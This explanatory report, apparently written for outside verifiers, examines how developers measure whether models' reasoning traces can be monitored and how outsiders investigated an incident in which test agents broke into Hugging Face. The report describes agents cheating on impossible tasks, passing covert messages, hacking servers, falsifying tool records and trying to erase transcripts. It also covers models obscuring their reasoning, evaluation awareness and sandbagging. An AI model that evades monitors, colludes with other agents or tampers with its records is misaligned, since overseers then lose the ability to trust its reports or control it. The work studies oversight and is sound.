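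Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 tool. The text the model was reading supported 64% of the tool's claims about themes, but only 28% of those about people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

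The post also reports an outside test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before the main training, the verbaliser normally learns from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. The testers trained one version on ordinary guesses and another on deliberately false ones. The two scored almost the same on reconstruction, 0.70 and 0.68, but an AI judge found only 7.6% of the first version's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. Training on reconstruction had lowered the first version's figure from 21%.

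One possible reason is that a few accurate words account for most of the reconstruction score. Both versions usually named the last token correctly, and a version trained only on descriptions of that token scored 0.67. The testers used one fairly old model and a small dataset, so the percentages may not apply to larger tools. But a good reconstruction score isn't evidence that the sentences are accurate.

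### What the developer would have to supply

A stored transcript contains text and metadata, but no activations. If the record includes the exact input, someone with the weights can recompute the activations by running the recorded text through the model again, as in inference verification. A missing system prompt would change them. A different model would produce its own activations, which are at best indirect evidence about the original model.

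If the developer won't share the weights, it could save activations during the run. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 two-byte numbers per layer would produce about a megabyte per token, or a terabyte for a million-token transcript. The verifier could apply an existing probe to the saved activations, but training a new one would require activations from many other runs whose correct labels the verifier knows. The verifier still couldn't intervene on the activations, because that requires running the model.

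The remaining option is for the developer to take the measurements for the verifier. Anthropic researchers produced the results on Claude models described here. Outsiders can't repeat them without access to the weights, but they can try the methods on open models, as the testers of the sentence tool did.

A verifier who relies on the developer's measurements should choose which transcripts and positions to examine, and should agree with the developer on the method and thresholds before anyone sees the results. The verifier should ask for the complete readouts, because a few striking words are easy to find in a long run. It could also include runs with planted hints, without telling the developer which ones, to measure the method's sensitivity and specificity.

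## What developers report about the reasoning of released models

Developers have their models' weights, raw reasoning traces and training records, so they can run tests that outsiders can't. They publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI measures whether a reader can predict what a model did, instead of measuring faithfulness directly. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call faithfulness too strict a requirement and possibly impossible to measure. For example, a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication isn't fully faithful, but any reader can fill in the step.

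OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, a second model, the monitor, reads part of the record and answers a question about the tested model's behaviour. The evaluations are of three types:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the prompt, as hint tests do. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
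- *Process* tests use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests concern something that researchers can measure in the output, such as whether a program games its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, written g-mean², is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores zero, because its specificity is zero, and one that flags at random has an expected score of at most 0.25. The score doesn't measure precision, which also depends on how common the behaviour is.

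Intervention tests also have to allow for answers that vary by chance. Guan and colleagues run each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without, the estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The hint then accounts for 0.6/0.8, or three quarters, of the hinted answers in runs with the hint.

At first, the researchers kept every question with a positive estimated effect. But if a hint does nothing, about half of the questions will show a positive effect by luck, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that wasn't there. The researchers now use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to select questions and the other 12 to calculate the score. A question qualifies only if its effect is more than 1.96 times the standard error. For example, if the model gives the hinted answer in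 6 of 18 runs without the hint, it has to give that answer in at least 12 of 18 runs with the hint for the question to qualify. If the same runs were used for selection and scoring, a question that qualified partly by luck would keep its exaggerated effect in the score.

This correction changed a published result. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability had appeared to fall late in a training run. Under the new rule, too few questions qualify after about step 600 to report a score. Guan and colleagues also read samples from before and after the drop, which supported the explanation that the drop was noise. The correction removed a result that looked bad for OpenAI, so it helps that they released the code. But they withheld the tests that use private or restricted data, so outsiders can't reproduce the full average.

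Some scores are also based on very few cases. OpenAI reports a result for process and outcome-property tests if there are at least three positive cases. With exactly three, the measured sensitivity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

### Reasoning length and the monitor's view

OpenAI gives the monitor either the reasoning alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything. In the December 2025 results, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer traces were also easier to monitor. OpenAI called most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect sycophancy. This fits the evidence from hint tests that a model can defer to someone's opinion without writing much about it.

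A monitorability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the model's reasoning traces were. A model that is easy to monitor when its user selects a high reasoning effort may be hard to monitor at a low one. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way requires more computation or slightly reduces capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each size of model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

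Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. An AI judge rates each trace for *legibility*, whether a person can follow it, and *coverage*, whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The researchers checked the judge on traces they had deliberately degraded, and then found high monitorability in several frontier models on difficult benchmarks.

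A verifier can run this test on raw traces without access to the model. But the test doesn't show whether the model used the reasoning. The trace with the argument "57 has no factors, so the answer is 57" is legible and leads to the answer, so it could score well even though it omits the professor's hint that caused the mistake. Emmons and colleagues present the measure as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

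### The fall for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and disclosed that its reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor sees | Astra's average score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
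| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

The reasoning-only score falls mostly because Astra's traces are shorter and more of them are empty or nearly empty. The gap is especially large when both models run at medium effort, because Astra's traces at that setting are much shorter than Sol's. When OpenAI compared long traces of similar length, the gap largely closed on three tests but persisted on two.

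In one of the two, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the trace gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. The extra text didn't help the monitor because it didn't mention the opinion's influence. Astra's wording was also sometimes less direct than Sol's. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate concealment.

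Astra's better score on actions and answers is partly genuine, because its final answers to some health and science questions cited the planted influence more often than Sol's did. Elsewhere, the score rose because Astra hid a violation less skilfully or because the monitor misjudged Sol. On one test at medium effort, most of Astra's advantage came from two runs in which the monitor missed something Sol had done.

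OpenAI separately measures *controllability*, which is how well a model follows instructions about its trace, such as writing it in lower case. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't change the style of its reasoning on request may also find it hard to disguise the content, as OpenAI argued in an earlier report, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra followed them in 60.9%.

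In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked which official had a certain nickname. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. Recalling a fact takes little or no written reasoning, so the trace could be irrelevant without affecting the answer. The test measures what a model can do when asked, so it doesn't show how often a model would misrepresent its reasoning unprompted.

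When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required.

### What the Astra comparison can support

OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down the fall, so its disclosure is more credible than a favourable claim from the company would be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, lists the fall among the seven most important facts about the model's safety. This openness is partly policy, since Guan and colleagues had promised in April that future system cards for frontier reasoning models would include these results.

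The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in the main comparison, so it assessed its own traces as well as Astra's. It might be biased towards its own text or interpret its own phrasing more easily, though neither could explain why more of Astra's traces were empty. OpenAI attributes part of the gap on the impossible coding tasks to the monitor's threshold for flagging traces. A verifier with access to both sets of traces could repeat the comparison with another developer's monitor.

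The fall also makes a favourable result in the same system card harder to interpret. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had each model continue them. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI judged misconduct from the reasoning, so a model that disclosed less could draw fewer flags without behaving better. Ignoring false alarms, the two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor were 47% as likely to catch Astra's misconduct as Sol's (34/73 = 0.47).

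That probably isn't the whole explanation. Seriously destructive actions are often visible without the reasoning, and some of OpenAI's other tests checked what the models did. In a set of very hard hacking tasks, Sol mounted a substantial attack on an off-limits decoy in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never attacked it. A verifier can accept that Astra behaved better on that test and still doubt that the 53% reduction in flags accurately measures improvement elsewhere.

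Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it didn't become less open on every subject. This is another reason to doubt the favourable results, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, an outside group, found still higher rates in its own tests and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

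### Recurrent computation

Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer, and that safety experts feared it would leave more of the reasoning unwritten. A looped transformer sends information through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that calculations too long for one pass have to go through the text. Looping fits more steps into each pass.

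Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. Ordinary layers also compute before each token, and a larger model might likewise need fewer written steps. In response to the reports, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes his statement but still describes the design as a step towards more opaque reasoning.

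If Pachocki is right, looping has not made Astra's passes vastly longer than those of a model from 2023. But depth limits only the number of successive steps, and a better-trained model may do more in each one.

The system card reports that, with reasoning switched off, Astra completed a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI adds that tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the length of task it can do this way. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers, but the ability matters at other settings too, because a model that relies less on written reasoning can complete tasks while revealing less of what it is doing.

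OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability, but it doesn't say the same of the shorter traces or the greater ability without reasoning. Both this statement and Pachocki's figure come from the developer, and a verifier would need details of the architecture to check either.

### How training can change what a model writes

In reinforcement learning, a developer usually rewards the result and does not grade the reasoning trace. Training still changes the trace, but only through the trace's effect on the result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that a trace may therefore contain things the developer penalises in outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

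Grading the trace removes this protection. Suppose a model writes "I'll return the expected outputs instead of fixing the function", and a grader lowers its reward for that sentence. The model can avoid the penalty by fixing the function, or by cheating without writing it down. If the grader can detect the cheating only from the trace, both responses earn the same reward. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that adding a monitor to the training reward could produce more capable and better aligned agents under light optimisation. OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the traces of its released models.

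Developers have also graded traces by accident. OpenAI built a system to detect such errors and found that some graders had access to the reasoning during the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the trajectories. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

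OpenAI's follow-up analysis found no measurable effect of the reasoning on the graders' rewards, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments that deliberately applied pressure to traces, the properties OpenAI examined changed little. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected.

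Redwood Research mostly agreed that major damage was unlikely. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by the accident, but also described a kind of damage that the analysis could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. They would make up 15 in every million trajectories overall (the review gives 150, apparently a slip), too few to change the average reward much. But if the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed, the model would still have been trained on 150 million tokens that discouraged it from mentioning the goal. The monitorability score could stay the same, because its tests don't measure such rare remarks.

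The reviewer thought this kind of suppression was plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%. The reviewer found the rest of the analysis very reasonable if OpenAI's undisclosed information supported its conclusion, but not convincing if OpenAI had selected what to report, so a reader's judgment depends on how far they trust OpenAI. For instance, outsiders can't calculate how much pressure the traces were under without knowing the scale of the training, which is commercially sensitive. The review improved the public evidence because OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

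OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of the reasoning. Even if that is right, rewards for the final output can change the style of the reasoning, and a new model can inherit habits from an older one if it trains on the older model's text. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these indirect effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. A verifier who asks a developer only whether it graded the reasoning would miss these indirect effects.

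In December 2025, OpenAI warned that limits on reasoning time or tokens give models an incentive to reason less. It had found no material decline in two frontier training runs, but noted that much larger runs might differ. Astra's lower scores come mainly from short traces, which such an incentive would produce. But a more capable model may also write less because it needs fewer written steps, and comparing Astra with Sol can't distinguish between these explanations.

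Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on reasoning traces is "progressively diminishing". He attributes this partly to models' growing ability to reason without writing it down and to control what they do write. He adds that agents now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of supervision.

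### Raw and summarised reasoning

These measurements use raw reasoning, but many verifiers receive a summary or only the final answer. OpenAI has hidden the raw trace from users since o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, so most outsiders cannot read it. Pachocki says the main reason is to avoid pressure to make the trace presentable, and a secondary one is to keep competitors from training on it. Avoiding that pressure may keep the reasoning informative.

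Some outside testers get more access, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. Apollo could not see Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. Users of open models can read the full trace.

A summary is a new text about the reasoning, so several of the checks described earlier don't work on it. The tested model may not have written the summary, so recomputing token probabilities can't authenticate it. Legibility and coverage ratings measure the quality of the summary rather than the reasoning. If the summary omits a hint, a reader can't tell whether the model failed to mention it or the summariser dropped it. A summary would probably also repeat any misleading terms in the original, such as "modularisation" for a workaround.

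Two results suggest that a reader who doesn't see the raw text can miss a lot. In Young's hint tests, models often mentioned a hint in their thinking text but left it out of their final answers. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, and monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning behind the replies than when they saw only the replies. Both results concern answers rather than summaries, and a good summary should preserve more than an answer does.

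If the developer cooperates, a verifier can measure how much a particular summariser reduces a monitor's performance. The developer would supply raw and summarised versions of runs with planted hints, and the verifier would apply the same monitor to both. If the monitor's specificity is 0.9 on both versions but its sensitivity falls from 0.8 on raw traces to 0.5 on summaries, its g-mean² score falls from 0.72 to 0.45. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs contain the behaviour, the verifier would then need to find no cases in 74 raw traces or in 119 summaries. If the raw traces can't leave the company, the developer could run the verifier's monitor on them and return the verdicts, but the verifier would have to trust the developer to run it as agreed.

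## Investigations by outsiders working from a company's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI held most of the records of what the agents had done, and it let three outsiders examine them: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they tested the records and what they found. Five weeks after it was published, METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the incident before a Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026).

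### The incident and the seven questions

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and many agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

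Agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, but the belief led agents to tamper with the records that the investigators later had to rely on.

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July.

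The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the agreed scope. The investigation therefore can't show that the week it covered was exceptional, although it can support a detailed account of that week.

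### Three rounds of data

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators ended up spending six days there over three visits, and their data grew each time:

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Signs of the intrusion | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The same set | 25–30% of messages about the attack |
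| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Any mention of the board's address, plus the earlier set | A bit over 90% of activity on the board |

They also received a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, so there were far fewer distinct messages and files. All the transcripts included the raw reasoning.

For the first set, OpenAI had searched for terms such as Hugging Face's web addresses and the weaknesses that the agents exploited. Such a search finds only the kinds of activity the searcher already knows about. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues tested the set against 100 random messages from the board. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had been given. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%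 of them.

The investigators had offered to publish from the smaller set if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI initially preferred this, because collecting everything they had asked for would take much longer. After its own test confirmed how much was missing, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simple rule that selected every ExploitGym run by either model between 7 and 13 July that contained the board's address. An outsider can work out what this rule would miss, such as an agent that attacked Hugging Face without accessing the board.

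The extra data changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their tool results. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was part of an agent's name and not a stage of a joint project, as they had thought. If they had published a report after the first visit, they could have been honest about its gaps and still have missed the falsified tool results.

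### Tracing messages to their authors

The message board gave the investigators a second record against which to test the transcripts. On the third visit, they drew a fresh random sample of 100 messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it found the probable author but not the action. In some of these cases the transcript ended before the message appeared, and in others the agent's computing environment had reset, which erases the most recent part of the transcript. It couldn't trace the last message at all. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one message probably appears in two categories.)

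Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one untraced message in 100, the sampling bound given earlier allows for almost 5% of messages to have come from other agents. They estimate that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of activity. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity. That calculation first gave 7.5%, and OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering it, so readers can't check the adjustment.

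The test has other limits:

- OpenAI supplied both records. Different systems had produced them, though, so anyone hiding an agent would have had to remove its messages as well as its transcript.
- Agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages within the package store. The investigators' understanding was consistent with this, but they didn't check it carefully.
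- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy.
- An AI agent did the searching. In the earlier round, the investigators' search found only half of the authors that OpenAI later identified. Errors of that kind make the data look less complete than it is, but a false match would have the opposite effect.

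### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators needed those times to determine how the attack spread, so they made their own estimates.

Their method relied on moments when an agent saw the time, such as in the output of a date command. They assumed that the steps between two such moments took equal time. Suppose an agent sees 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 140. The method places step 110 a quarter of the way through, at 14:05. If step 105 was a command that ran for 15 minutes, step 110 actually happened at about 14:16.

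Wijk and colleagues checked the method in two ways. First, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. This check is biased in the method's favour because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden times had close neighbours.

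Second, they asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were at moments when an agent had seen a clock, and the method's estimates for these were accurate to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. With only ten of these tested, as many as a quarter of such estimates could still be badly wrong (at 95% confidence), so this check adds only modest support.

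The times are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face around midday on 11 July. They are less reliable for determining which of two agents acted first. The method dated one apparent case of tampering to before the message board existed, which the investigators think was an error.

### What rested on OpenAI's word

OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign of it. They couldn't check this directly, because they had no independent access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

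The tracing test gives some indirect evidence that nobody had cut many of the passages in which agents wrote messages, since the search would then have failed more often than it did. The test can't detect deleted reasoning, because removing a paragraph of thought leaves every message traceable. Recomputing the model's output could in principle have tested the reasoning text, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

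Other parts of the account also depend on OpenAI's statements. OpenAI attested that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and that the investigators were missing no critical steps between 26 June and that date. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the wipe. OpenAI stated that the research model was never intended for release. The investigators mark such claims with phrases like "OpenAI stated", so readers can separate them from findings that someone tested.

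### Records that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that agents had falsified, so they don't accurately record the command that ran or its result. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 50% did under a looser definition.

These entries were false from the moment the system wrote them, so a hash chain would have preserved them intact. The raw reasoning was more useful. In one transcript, the agent noted right after a test that the displayed result wasn't the real one. The investigators searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning to fool the grader, and found none. They aren't sure why the agents worried about one part of the transcript and not the other, and a future model might not make the same distinction.

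The figure of 96 is a minimum. The AI classifier that produced it overlooked several cases, including tampering by the agent that had founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues also list things that they couldn't rule out:

- Some agents may have falsified results more subtly, in ways that leave no visible sign.
- Some may have succeeded in erasing earlier parts of their transcripts. Many tried, and no attempt seemed to work, but a reset would also have erased the evidence of a successful attempt.
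- After 13 July, agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may have given them new ways to reach stored logs.

The investigators think that undetected large-scale tampering is unlikely, because they would have expected to see some cases in the wide gap between crude tests and tampering that removes its own traces. The argument is sensible, but it depends on searches known to have missed cases. It would be stronger if somebody had planted moderately subtle falsifications in a few transcripts and measured how many the searches caught.

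### Why the agents attacked

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. Much of the evidence is what the agents wrote in their reasoning and messages, which may not reflect their actual motives, but their behaviour supports the same conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little use for stolen answers. They thought they still lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned.

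Nobody could test this explanation by experiment. If the investigators had had access to the research model, they might have told some agents that no grader would read their transcripts, then checked whether those agents still took part in an attack.

### AI agents as investigators

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens each, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, running as agents that directed other agents. OpenAI's rate limits affected how quickly this could be done. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one pass through all 1,300 would take about 160 minutes under the initial limit and 16 minutes under the limit on the last visit. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

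The investigators ran 12 searches across the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, and read selected passages themselves. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the output from several searches, so human attention was still the limiting factor.

The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results altogether. When the investigators looked for agents that considered alerting a human, the search returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. (None of those agents went on to alert anyone.)

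Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had made the episode sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

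Even more awkwardly, Sol had taken part in the incident, and OpenAI's final dataset included 122 of Sol's transcripts. Sol had cooperated with other agents in conduct it knew was unwanted, and was now judging that conduct. Reading the transcripts might have encouraged it to side with those agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected any.

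These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. If the report quotes an agent celebrating breaking into a server, a person has read that passage, so Sol's judgement hardly matters. Counts and negative findings depend much more on Sol. One example is the finding that agents frequently planned to evade automated security checks but very rarely planned to avoid detection by people. Sol would produce the same result if it interpreted misconduct charitably. OpenAI's researchers had formed a similar impression from their own work, which gives the finding some support, although their search for severe deception was still under way.

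Repeating a few of the searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI might not have wanted to send unreleased reasoning to a competitor, but it could have run an open model on its own machines. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they point out that people could not have done the work at all in the time available.

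### Where separately held records agree

Hugging Face kept its own logs and published a timeline of the intrusion. Its account agrees most clearly with OpenAI's records on how the attack ended. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI dates the last meaningful attack to the same day, and the transcripts show agents discovering that their stolen credentials had stopped working. The two companies' systems recorded opposite sides of the same event, so this agreement is good evidence that the date is correct and those parts of the transcripts are genuine.

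Agreement on other points is weaker evidence. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the break-in from timelines that Hugging Face and OpenAI had produced, so their account can't confirm those details. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as theirs. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't check its claims, but OpenAI had drawn on their investigation when writing it, so a finding that appears in both reports may have been made only once.

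Hugging Face's logs could also help answer questions that OpenAI's records leave open. For example, agents tried to create accounts on the site, and OpenAI said it had seen no successful attempt. Hugging Face's account records would be a better source on whether any attempts succeeded.

In a smaller incident, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its evaluations and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the Philadelphia police confirmed that Anthropic had notified them, and said the tip was dated 18 July and had been flagged as spam. The police had their own copy of the tip, so there is evidence of the submission beyond Anthropic's transcript, which identifies the model that wrote it.

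Outsiders who start from an incident rather than a company's records have more trouble identifying who was responsible. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* mentions that Transluce, a research group, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents only presumed to be linked to OpenAI. As with the fourth email in Zhao's example, another record would be needed to establish who acted.

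### Reviews with other kinds of access

The Hugging Face investigators had plenty of records but couldn't run the main model. In a pilot exercise early in 2026, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Investigators with such access can run new tests, but these, like any rerun, are limited as evidence about past events.

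Outside evaluators who have access to a model still need statements from its developer. In 2025, OpenAI had outside groups test GPT-5 using their own methods. One of them, METR, estimated the model's time horizon, but its evaluation also relied on statements from OpenAI that it hadn't checked. Evaluators rely on developers for questions about training, for example, because nobody can answer such questions just by giving the model tasks.

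METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low, and lists such reviews from October 2025 onwards. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material helps a reviewer find flaws in an argument, but the answers are still statements by the developer and need checking like any others.

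Anthropic planned to change that section, and METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one and an explanation of the differences. Readers can see how METR's opinion changed with the text. If only the final version had appeared, they would not have seen any problem that Anthropic had already fixed.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much the terms of outside review can vary within a few weeks. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. They could assess whether the company's reasoning is coherent, but they could not test its facts because they had no underlying records.

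The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out of an 11-week investigation in which Anthropic shared extensive internal data. METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR still published a disagreement on an important point.

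Evidence gathered with inside access varies in strength. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate uses Anthropic's own version of a public index. In informal polls and interviews, staff also told METR that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Their answers are evidence of what they believe, and people can be badly wrong about their own productivity.

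### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

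Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly that it removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less favorable terms, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

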